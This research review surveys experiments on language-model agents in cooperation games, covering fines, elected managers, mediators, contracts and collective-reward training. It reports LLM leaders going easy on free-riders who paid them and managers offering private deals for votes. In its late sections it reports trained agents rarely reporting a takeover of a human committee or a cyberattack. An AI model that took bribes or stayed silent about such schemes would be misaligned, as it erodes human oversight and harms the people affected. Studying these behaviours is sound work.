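In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. This does not contradict the 2026 results, because a single prompt asked these agents to assign both punishments and rewards, while agents in SILICA's and Teo's games could only fine. All the models in the earlier experiment gave more rewards than punishments. If a model tends to use whatever option the prompt offers, it does much less damage when one of the options is a reward.

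The agents in 2025 that disliked being fined could also move to the group without sanctions, and those who stayed could keep cooperating. In a fixed group of four, an agent that objects to the fines can only contribute less or fine someone in return, and either response makes the group poorer.

The high contributions in 2025 may not have depended on sanctions. In SILICA, Llama-3.1-8B's contributions rose from 55 to 97 percent of its endowment without fines, and the larger Llama might have done the same. But Affonso found that Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated, and 22 percent after its opponent defected. Its high contributions in 2025 must therefore have depended on something in that setup, possibly the rewards, the fines or the wording. Testing it in fixed groups with rewards only, fines only, both and neither would show whether the sanctions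 mattered.

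## 2026: leaders, courts, mediators and contracts in place of fines between equals

In most of the experiments so far, agents spent their own tokens to fine others, and each could leave that cost to the rest of the group. During 2026 several researchers replaced this with enforcement by a manager, a leader with a budget for fines, a court, a regulator, a mediator or a binding contract. Mediators and contracts gave the best results, but the researchers' own code ran them and no agent could corrupt them. When a language model held the power to fine, it was sometimes lenient toward free-riders who paid it.

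### A manager who can fine and reward

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (August 2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues had five agents play a public goods game and made one of them the manager. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.6. The manager saw every contribution, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowered or raised a worker's earnings by 3.

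According to the payoff formula, the manager still pays for punishment out of its own earnings, but it cannot leave the job to others because nobody else can punish. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by withholding its whole endowment, but loses 15 if the manager spends 5 on fining it. The manager can therefore make free-riding unprofitable for two workers at a time, but not for three.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and told every agent to maximize its own earnings. In their abstract, they write that Grok went from cooperating 16 percent of the time to 100 percent once a manager could punish it. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95 percent. The researchers also count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so average contributions are more informative. These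 are the averages in groups without a manager, out of 20 tokens:

| Model | No messages | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Once agents could talk, only Qwen still often gave nothing. It contributed something 62 percent of the time with messages alone and 56 to 76 percent with messages and a manager, depending on how the group chose the manager. So in groups running on a single model, there is little sign that the manager added much to the effect of talking.

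Mixed groups provide better evidence that managers help. Seyedin and colleagues formed groups from five of the six models and let the agents in every group send messages. With an elected manager, agents contributed something 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, the rate was 80.5 to 90 percent in the five mixes that included Qwen and 99.5 percent in the mix that left it out. When Qwen and Grok were both present and nobody could punish them, their contributions drifted toward zero by round 20.

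Each mix without a manager had only two runs, and results in this game vary a lot. The researchers tested groups with no manager and no messages twice, and Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one set of runs and 55.5 percent in the other. Still, the rate fell in all five mixes with Qwen, which is unlikely to be chance.

A model's own contributions did not predict how well it managed others. Groups managed by Grok earned the second most, although Grok rarely contributed when left alone, and groups managed by GPT-4o came fifth of six. These earnings may reflect rewards more than enforcement. In one test, a Claude manager and four Grok workers gained 1,520 tokens over 20 rounds, but full contribution alone produces only 1,200. The extra 320 presumably came from rewards, which create two new tokens for each one spent, although the table with these results lists no rewards or punishments.

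### Salaries, elections and hidden punishment

Most groups with managers elected them every five rounds, after speeches and private messages to voters. When the researchers added a salary of 5 tokens per round, three models that had never offered private deals began to do so. Gemini made 7.2 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), DeepSeek 4.2 and Grok 1.4. Claude and Qwen, which had already made such offers without a salary, made more. GPT-4o made none with or without a salary.

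How much of this was abuse of office is debatable. In one message that the researchers classify as a deal offer, Claude promises to reward cooperators and asks for the recipient's vote, as an honest candidate might. One of Qwen's deal offers proposes only that both agents contribute 10 tokens. The parties kept 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

Voters almost never removed a manager. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model held 27 elections and kept the incumbent every time. Mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48 elections, with Claude and Grok replacing each other. Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of accountability, because challengers split the opposition vote. But nearly everyone in the mixed groups was already contributing, so voters had little reason to want a change. A better test of accountability would start with a manager that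 punishes contributors or leaves its budget unspent.

The researchers also varied who could see the punishments. In the transparent version, everyone saw the fine and the manager's justification. In the anonymous version, fined agents saw only that they had lost tokens. Agents broke their promises about contributions slightly more often in the anonymous version. The rate rose from zero to 2.0 percent of messages for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok, while Qwen's stayed near 21 percent. With at most five runs per condition, differences this small could be chance. These rates measure the workers' honesty, and the researchers do not report whether managers punished less fairly in the anonymous version.

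### A leader who can take payments

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, November 2026) tested abuse of office more directly. Five agents play 15 rounds with 10 points each per round, and one of them is the leader throughout. The leader has a budget for fines that it cannot keep or spend on anything else, so no agent has to give up its own points to punish others. Each point a member contributes also earns the leader 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game, so even a selfish leader has a reason to fine free-riders.

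In some games, members could also offer the leader payments with a short note. The design comes from a 2017 experiment with people, in which a leader who accepted a payment could not punish the payer, but in these games leaders could take the payment and still fine the payer, so any leniency was their choice. In a third set of games, one scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round.

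All the agents in a game ran on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, both reasoning models. Everyone's prompt set the goal of maximizing their own earnings, and some leaders also had instructions to maximize the group's earnings, or to put the group first if the two conflicted. Each arrow below shows how members' average contributions, out of 10 points, differed between games where past conduct was private and games where everyone saw it:

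| Model and leader's instructions | Fines only | Payments allowed | One scripted free-rider who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 7.52 → 8.06 | 6.28 → 4.90 | 6.29 → 3.15 |
| Luna, group's earnings too | 5.47 → 5.71 | 4.64 → 4.02 | 3.67 → 1.62 |
| Luna, group first | 5.69 → 6.16 | 5.25 → 4.69 | 3.29 → 2.77 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 6.18 → 5.58 | 5.19 → 4.91 | 5.22 → 4.32 |
| Haiku, group's earnings too | 4.82 → 4.86 | 4.38 → 4.37 | 3.93 → 4.16 |
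| Haiku, group first | 2.09 → 2.80 | 1.93 → 2.78 | 2.21 → 1.36 |

Members contributed most under self-interested leaders, who had no responsibility for the group. This is probably because every fine immediately lowers the group's earnings, so leaders told to maximize those earnings punish less. In Luna games with private payments, free-riders who offered nothing lost an average of 7.7 points under self-interested leaders, but only 2.1 to 2.3 under the others.

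Free-riders who did offer a payment to a self-interested Luna leader were fined only 1.8 points. When each contributed point returns 0.5, a member gains 5 points by keeping all 10. A fine of 7.7 points more than cancels that gain, but a member who pays the leader 1 point and is fined 1.8 still comes out 2.2 points ahead. Leaders instructed to put the group first reduced their average fine by a similar proportion when offered a payment, from 2.3 points to 0.7.

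Part of this gap may come from which members chose to pay. Luna members who escaped a fine after making an offer usually made another and free-rode again, so offers would be concentrated in games whose leaders were already lenient. The comparison shows only an association between payments and leniency, as Baltaji and Varshney say. Luna members also gave 16.5 percent less under self-interested leaders when payments were possible. This is firmer evidence of harm, because the researchers decided which games allowed payments.

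In Haiku groups, members hardly ever offered payments, and leaders who received one usually fined the member at least as heavily. But the leaders often fined so much that they used up the gains from cooperation. With a scripted free-rider and full disclosure, these groups earned 56 to 58 points per round. They would have earned 50 if everyone had kept their points and nobody had fined anyone, and 110 on average if the other four had contributed everything.

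### How disclosure spread the bribes

In the disclosed games, every agent saw past contributions, offers to the leader, whether the leader accepted or refused them, and fines. The members had no vote and could not fine the leader, so they could act on evidence of corruption only by changing their own behavior.

Many Luna members changed it by offering payments themselves. Average offers quadrupled under self-interested leaders and tripled under the others. After an offer that brought no fine, members under self-interested leaders offered again and free-rode in 94 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent when conduct was private. Members seem to have learned from the record that a small payment could replace a contribution. When payments were impossible, Luna contributions were slightly higher with disclosure, so disclosure did damage only when bribery was possible.

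A leader could break this pattern by refusing an offer. After a refusal, Luna members contributed 1.2 to 3.2 points more in the next round.

Imitating bribes cannot fully explain the effect of disclosure. When the scripted free-rider was present, disclosure also lowered contributions in two of the three kinds of Haiku group, although Haiku members made almost no offers. They may have given less because they saw someone giving nothing, as people often do in that situation. The researchers disclosed everything at once, so they cannot separate the effect of seeing free-riders from the effect of seeing a leader excuse them. Publishing fines but not offers in some games, and offers but not fines in others, would help separate these effects.

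Every game also had a leader, so although the experiment shows how a leader can fail, it doesn't show whether a group does better with a corruptible leader than with none, or than with members who fine one another.

### A market with a court, a regulator and a mediator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compares fines between equals with the alternatives, though in a market and not a public goods game. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. The agents had to barter, and one that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding scripted cheats that always took the goods and delivered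 nothing, until there were 16 of them.

Agents could always send messages. Each of the other versions added one institution to this baseline. The table shows average earnings per honest agent over 200 rounds:

| Institution | How it works | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out a trade for both parties if both ask it to | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new ones | 1,352 |
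| Regulator | A program warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No enforcement | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's trading record as a score | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint costs 1, and a guilty agent pays 5, of which 3 go to the victim | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to remove 3 from another | 685 |

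Agents earned least under costly sanctions, little more than half of what they earned with no enforcement. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others. They do not report how often agents paid to punish, and their totals make the explanation doubtful. If nobody had punished, earnings should have resembled those in the market with messages only. But agents who could sanction earned 189 points in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheat arrived, compared with 318 without sanctions. Fines could account for that whole loss if the 18 agents together spent about 12 points a round on them, since each point spent destroys four. Agents may also have traded less for fear of being fined. Either way, the problem may have been too much punishment rather than too little. The court results raise the same doubt. Ng and Shen say that agents rarely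 used the court, yet earnings were well below the baseline from the start.

The mediator worked by making cheating impossible in trades that both parties delegated to it, since both then delivered at once and neither could keep the other's goods without delivering its own. Delegating was free, so honest agents lost nothing by it. Agents delegated 57.8 percent of their trades, and the remaining trades between honest agents went through without cheating. The mediator's advantage over messages alone grew from 41 points in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50, when there were nearly as many cheats as honest agents.

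The prompt also helped, by calling delegation the agents' strongest tool against defection and recommending it with partners who had cheated before.

Each institution had only one run, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. In a later test of the mediator, Ng and Shen replaced the scripted cheats with language-model saboteurs, and honest agents' earnings rose by 14 percent with the first version. Ng and Shen believe these saboteurs were so inept that they helped the market, but totals may also vary that much between runs. If so, the mediator's 15 percent lead over choice of partners could result from chance. Its lead over costly sanctions is far larger and much less likely to be due to chance.

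### Mediators and contracts in a public goods game

*CoopEval*, which appeared in April 2026 and at the machine-learning conference ICML that summer, includes a small public goods game. Three players each either contribute their 1 point or keep it, and the multiplier is 1.5. Everyone ends with 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. The researchers played six models against one another in every combination, under four kinds of rules:

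- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, so they can stop contributing if someone else does.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners every round and see their recent record. In one version, they also see the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and it announces in advance what it will do for each number of players who delegate.
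- **Contracts:** players can sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each choice. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

To set up a mediator or a contract, each player proposes one and the group votes. A good mediator contributes for everybody if all three players delegate, and for nobody otherwise. If the other two delegate, a player gets 1.5 points by joining them and 1 point by staying out. A good contract could give every contributor 1 point, half from each of the other two players. Contributing normally loses a player half a point, so the payment turns that into a gain of half a point, whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out.

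| Rules | Average earnings | Share of the possible gain | Earnings after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no added rules | 1.017 | 3% | 1.000 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 1.051 | 10% | – |
| Reputation, without them | 1.086 | 17% | – |
| Repetition | 1.166 | 33% | 1.497 |
| Mediation | 1.237 | 47% | 1.500 |
| Contracts | 1.438 | 88% | 1.498 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more make up a growing share of the population, but the models themselves do not change. Mediation's main weakness was that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. It improves so much because these two models earn less and shrink to a small share of the population. Reputation did worst of the four. Across all the games, models cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record.

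Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than if nobody had ever contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages are very uncertain because each combination was repeated only three times, but they illustrate that a binding agreement can raise the group's earnings and still leave one party worse off than with no agreement.

None of the four kinds of rules in *CoopEval* lets a player pay to fine another, so the paper cannot show whether mediators or contracts work better than fines between equals.

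The study bears on the dispute about reasoning. With no added rules, the recent models nearly always defected across the four games, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, kept its point in about 80 percent of its public goods decisions, although it had contributed in 96 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's study. The researchers suggest that developers may now train all models on written reasoning, including those that answer immediately.

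A simpler explanation is that the prompt told every model to maximize its own points and labeled the choices with neutral codes. A model that follows this instruction has no reason to contribute in a single round, however much or little it reasons. Li and Shirado set no such goal, so their finding that reasoning reduces giving can still hold for models that aren't given one.

### What prevention takes for granted

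Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. The simulation in *Guardrails Between Agents* offers one argument for this. After 49 of its 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent offended again. But 54 of the sanctions went to one agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to create conflict, so the result mostly shows one agent following its instructions. A mediator would not need to change such an agent's mind, only to stop it from keeping the other party's goods.

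The market results also support the conclusion, though less strongly than the gap between 1,556 points with the mediator and 685 with costly sanctions suggests. Unlike the mediator, costly sanctions act after the offense and agents have to pay for them. The regulator is a fairer comparison. It also acts after the offense, but it punishes every offense and costs honest agents nothing. Agents earned 1,288 points with the regulator, so they earned 21 percent more with the mediator, based on one run of each.

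The mediator and the regulator were both part of the researchers' code, and they earned nothing and could not accept payments. The same was true of the program that transferred points under the contracts in *CoopEval*. Agents may assume that such an administrator exists. The self-governing groups that Niranjani and colleagues studied did so when they wrote penalties for the simulation or an overseer to impose. Outside a simulation, someone has to run the mediator, and Baltaji and Varshney found that a Luna leader's fines fell sharply for members who paid it. A language model running a mediator might also favor agents who pay it, but no experiment here tested this.

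Mediators and contracts also need terms that someone can check. A program can check whether a player contributed a point or delivered two units of a good, but not whether an agent did careful work on a shared project, which is the limit Huang and colleagues identified. The market has a milder version of this problem. In the most damaging attack on the mediator, saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could confirm the trades but not the motives. The mediator could guarantee any trade that two agents agreed to, but it could not restore their willingness to deal with each other. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents traded with one another 28.5 percent less than when the cheats were scripted, and over the whole run they earned 13.3 percent less.

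Checkable terms are not enough if agents can afford the penalty for breaking them. Contracts were the best of the four rules in CoopEval but did worse than the baseline in the market, where each trade needed its own contract. Agents in the market rejected or ignored nearly a third of the 4,817 contracts proposed, and broke 21 percent of those that came due, paying the penalty. In CoopEval, one agreement covered the whole game, and a well-chosen payment made breaking it unprofitable.

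Fines between equals require much less. Members need to see what someone did and have something to pay with, but they don't have to agree on terms beforehand or trust anyone to hold the goods. That may be a reason to keep fines available where agents belong to rival owners and no neutral party exists, even though fines performed worst in the one experiment that compared them with the alternatives.

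## Autumn 2026: newer reasoning models and models trained in groups

Fines did not help the small models that Bin Tareaf and Teo tested, but at least one larger model contributes more when other members can punish it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested this model at several points during its training. It always gave 94 to 97 percent of its endowment when punishment was possible, but its contributions without punishment ranged from 31 to 81 percent, even though it was a reasoning model throughout. This result and two October studies of newer models suggest that a model's training and the goal in its prompt matter at least as much as whether it reasons.

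### Repaying generous partners

The reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, were all from OpenAI and dated from early 2025 or before. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The two players earn 5 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other player earns 2.

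The partners followed scripts. An extortionate partner defects often, cooperates just enough to tempt the other player into cooperating, and prevents the other player from earning more than it does. A generous partner always rewards cooperation and is lenient about defection. The researchers also varied what they told the model about the partner's reputation and whether the partner's face looked pleased or regretful after each round.

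The three reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones. Three older standard models made the same distinction less sharply, cooperating 74.4 percent of the time with generous partners. (For extortionate partners the paper prints 33.4 percent, the same figure as for partners with a bad reputation. This is probably a copying error, because the other averages imply something between 20 and 26.)

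| Player | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation with generous partners in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 56.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 56.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 52.3% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.4% | 0% |
| People | – | 52% |

Overall, the reasoning models cooperated no less than the older ones. GPT-5.2 cooperated more than GPT-4o, whereas in Li and Shirado's one-round games o1 had cooperated far less than GPT-4o. The comparison between newer and older models is imperfect because de Melo and colleagues asked the newer models to explain every decision but didn't ask the older ones to do so in the main runs.

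This behavior is conditional cooperation, or cooperating with those who cooperate. Unlike a conditional cooperator, a free-rider would take advantage of a lenient partner. But a selfish player who plans ahead also has a reason to keep a generous partner cooperating until the last round, when the partner can no longer respond. GPT-5.2 may have been this kind of player, since it defected in all 90 of its last rounds with generous partners, even when it expected them to cooperate. Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated in all 90, which selfish planning can't explain.

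Conditional cooperation also differs from enforcement. Against a partner who defects, switching to defection raises a player's own earnings from 2 points to 3, whereas imposing a fine in a public goods game lowers them. The low rate of cooperation with extortionate partners therefore doesn't show that any of these models would give up points to punish a free-rider, even though Claude 4.6 Sonnet's stated reason for one defection was to signal that it would "not tolerate exploitation". In a group without fines, conditional cooperators may even speed up a collapse in cooperation, because each one that cuts its contribution gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

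### Thinking at the time or training beforehand

De Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more whatever the partner did. The older models still cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they copied a partner who defected. The reasoning models cooperated in every round.

When the researchers set the reasoning models' thinking effort to its minimum, the models still cooperated in all but one round. This suggests they understood the game largely because of how their developers had trained them, not only because they thought longer before each move. The result is not conclusive, because minimum effort still allows some thinking, and the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, data and safety training. De Melo and colleagues point out that a cleaner test would turn thinking on and off in one model. Li and Shirado had done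 this with two models, and contributions fell slightly in one and to zero in the other.

Better reasoning can also help a group whose members harm it by mistake. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication of the GovSim fishery experiments, found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Agents in GovSim often misjudged how much they could safely take, so a model that calculates well has an advantage even if it is no more generous. In a one-round game, good calculation favors free-riding instead, although the recent models in *CoopEval* showed that free-riding doesn't require a reasoning mode.

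### Contributing when there is nothing to protect

The goal stated in the prompt can change contributions as much as reasoning does. Huynh, Pham and colleagues showed this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), using a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120, they keep the units they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out those units with probability p.

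If each player contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to end with 40 × (1 − p). Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, and each unit contributed is lost.

Four of the five models contributed heavily even at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues then added an opening that said the only thing that mattered was the player's own final cash payoff. These are the average contributions at zero risk, out of 40 units:

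| Model | Neutral wording | Same wording, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Telling the models to maximize their earnings nearly eliminated giving in two of them and cut it by about three-quarters in a third. A researcher who compared a standard model given no goal with a reasoning model given this one could easily attribute the difference to reasoning. Huynh and colleagues did not test an instruction to help the group, so they can't say whether the models gave less because the goal was selfish or because any clear goal would have made them calculate more carefully.

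When asked separately whether reaching the target or keeping everything paid better, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually chose correctly, yet they contributed nearly the same amount whether the risk was low or high. Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that post-training (the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant) may teach models to contribute their share unless told otherwise.

Generous partners led to lower contributions here, the opposite of their effect in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 8.5 units over the game when the other five players never contributed, and 4.5 when they always gave the maximum. Luna gained nothing by contributing more once the others were certain to reach the target. Whether a model repays generosity or exploits it depends partly on the payoffs, so the prisoner's dilemma results may not apply to a group with a common pot.

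Neither October study let players pay to punish one another. The closest test of such recent models is Baltaji and Varshney's game, where only a leader could fine. Tuoti built a shared pasture to test whether agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek-R1 would develop graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher for repeat offenders. The agents could add or remove cows and send messages, but could not fine anyone. In preliminary runs, the commons failed in four recurring ways. It is therefore still uncertain how readily the strongest current models would fine a free-rider at their own expense.

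### One reward for the whole team

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning changed the training instead of the prompt. They first trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 38,374 worked examples, including written reasoning, from another model. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, which share files and a message board. The tasks include rebuilding software, analyzing companies and proving theorems.

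The method, called reinforcement learning from collective rewards, adds up everything that all the agents in a team earn:

R = sum of the rewards earned by every agent in the team.

For most tasks, the training program runs 16 attempts and compares each attempt's R with their average. If a team does better than average, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely, including the messages of a specialist who did nothing useful. If the team does worse, training makes all of it less likely, including the work of its best member. Small exceptions include penalties for an agent's own badly formed commands.

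An Avalon agent has no private account in training, unlike a player in a public goods game, so it can't gain at its teammates' expense. Its reward is the group's reward, which goes further than Huang and colleagues' proposal that agents add the group's payoff to their own. But the agent gets no practice at giving up something of its own, so it won't necessarily be generous in a game where it can keep tokens for itself.

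When the chief executive fires a specialist, that specialist loses no more reward than the rest of the team, because training treats its work exactly like theirs. Being fired can change what the specialist does next, but it is not a punishment in the sense that a fine is.

### The same model with and without punishment

The researchers tested saved versions of the model from step 50 to step 200 of this training, in games on which they had not explicitly trained it. These are the average contributions to the public good:

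| Training step | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 94–97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% |
| 200 | 51% | 94–97% |

The right-hand column gives the range over all tested versions, which showed no trend. Punishment was associated with contributions at least 13 percentage points higher at step 100 and at least 63 points higher at step 150. Without punishment, all versions contributed generously at first, but in versions from step 150 onward contributions collapsed as the game went on. In 71 percent of those runs nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23 percent at step 100.

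This is much stronger evidence that fines can work among language models than the high contributions in the 2025 experiment, where agents chose their group, because here the same versions played both games. It also fits one explanation for the failures in SILICA, that most models were already contributing nearly everything by the end, which left fines little room to raise contributions. The step-150 model had a serious free-riding problem that almost completely disappeared with punishment.

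Zarov and colleagues report the contributions but not how many fines agents paid to impose, what a fine cost or how much the pot was multiplied. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether agents contributed because they expected fines, and so rarely had to impose them, or fined one another constantly, as the o3-mini agents at high effort seem to have done in 2025, and ended up poorer.

The difference could easily determine whether the group benefits, so high contributions alone don't show that punishment made these agents better off. If the game had SILICA's rules, with 20 points per round, a return of 0.4 per point and fines that remove three points for each point spent, raising contributions from 31 to 95 percent would earn each member another 7.7 points per round. If each member then spent just 2 points per round on fines, the group would lose 8 points per member, which is more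 than the gain.

The model was already giving at least 94 percent with punishment at the first reported test, so the results also don't show that collective rewards taught it to respond to punishment. It may have learned this from ordinary text, from the worked examples or in the first 50 training steps. Training mainly changed what the model did when nobody could punish it. In that condition, its contributions rose, collapsed and then partly recovered.

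The reversals are hard to explain by reasoning alone, because the model was a reasoning model at every step. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model to work alone on the same tasks with the same computing power, so the changes could have come from the collective reward, the particular tasks or reinforcement learning in general.

### More caution and less reporting

The clearest evidence of how the model's reasoning changed comes from a different game, the stag hunt. Eight agents each choose either a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens, or a stag, which yields more but only if at least six agents choose it. During training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent.

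As the agents cooperated less, their reasoning grew from about 700 words each to about 1,100. They wrote more about safety, and the share mentioning the guaranteed payoff rose from 84 percent to at least 96 percent. One agent wrote that only four others had chosen the stag in the last round and that a hare was the safe play. The share mentioning self-interest fell from 30 percent at step 50 to between 18 and 25 percent near the end.

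Reasoning reduces cooperation here in a different way from the "calculated greed" in Li and Shirado's title. A cautious agent might well contribute if it trusted the others, and the threat of fines could give it a reason to trust them. This explanation would fit the public goods results, but Zarov and colleagues do not report the same analysis of reasoning for that game, so it is untested there.

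Another game divided eight agents into two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool for all eight. At training step 50, agents spent 56 percent of their tokens against the other team. This fell to about 2 percent by steps 150 to 165 and then rose to 10 to 12 percent. Agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent this way and gave some to their own team. The pool for all eight never received more than 1 percent, so training on a team's reward evidently did not produce concern for everyone.

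Contributions to the public goods game stayed high even after spite fell and agents stopped attacking the other team, which suggests that those contributions didn't depend on a general taste for harming others. This is only a hint that the threat of fines was the main reason agents contributed, because fining a free-rider in one's own group is different from attacking another team.

In three further scenarios, agents could report wrongdoing to people outside the group. They almost always refused to take part in the wrongdoing, but as training went on they reported it much less often in two of the scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, which involved a doctored safety report, reporting fell but was back at 68 percent by step 190, with no significant net change over the whole run.

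| Scenario | Reported at step 50 | Lowest rate afterward | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control away from a human committee | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Joining a cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |
| Signing a doctored safety report | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |

Obeying a rule without helping to enforce it resembles second-order free-riding. But ordinary second-order free-riders leave enforcement to others, and in most later runs of the first two scenarios nobody enforced the rule. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. If they are right, a model can keep behaving well while losing the habit of enforcing good behavior in others, and a test that measures only contributions would miss the change.

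Contributions in the public goods game stayed high because agents could punish. When a rule could not be enforced, agents sometimes ignored it. In one scenario, a crew of eight would run out of air unless two left to die. The agents could draw lots, but the result was not binding. The crew survived in every run up to step 190. At step 200, in 2 of 30 runs, most of the agents drawn stayed aboard, nobody volunteered in their place, and the air ran out.

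### Starting with language and starting without it

Reinforcement-learning agents without language have to learn what punishment does. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), for example, agents play Clean Up, the polluted-river game described earlier, and can hit one another with a punishment beam. A network that has never fired the beam has not learned how other agents might respond to being hit.

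A pretrained language model can work out much of this from the rules. Avalon contributed heavily under punishment in a game absent from its training, which suggests that it did so from the rules rather than by losing tokens thousands of times. But a model that knows what a fine is may not know whom to fine. Several of Teo's models mostly fined high contributors, although they too had learned from a great deal of human text.

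Training on rewards can add social behavior that a model did not learn from text, or remove behavior that it did. Hughes and colleagues had to build envy into their agents before punishing others was reliably worthwhile for them. The agents in Avalon began with more social habits, some of which weakened when training did not reward them. The choice of reward therefore matters as much for language models as it did for the older agents, although language models start with very different behavior.

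A collective reward might solve the second-order dilemma. When all agents learn from the total, a fine that costs the group 4 tokens and brings in 10 counts as a gain for the agent that paid to impose it. The same reward would discourage fines that achieve nothing, because they lower the total. Avalon's training did not include such fines, so this remains untested there. Researchers could train one copy of a model on individual rewards and another on collective rewards in the same public goods game, then compare which agents each copy fines.

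Two other projects show why such an experiment would need care. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when agents learn together, a strategy that works against current partners may fail once those partners have learned too. This is less of a problem for Avalon's agents because they share one set of weights and one reward.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) trains language-model agents on a curriculum (a planned sequence of games) in which four-player public goods games without punishment come before one where players can be fined. The prompt for the earlier games tells each player that its sole objective is to maximize its own score, and each token contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor. A good learner should conclude that contributing lowers its score, and it may carry that lesson into the game with fines, where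 it could be wrong. If such an agent then free-rides, the order of the games may be the reason. Testing this would require teaching some agents the games in reverse order.
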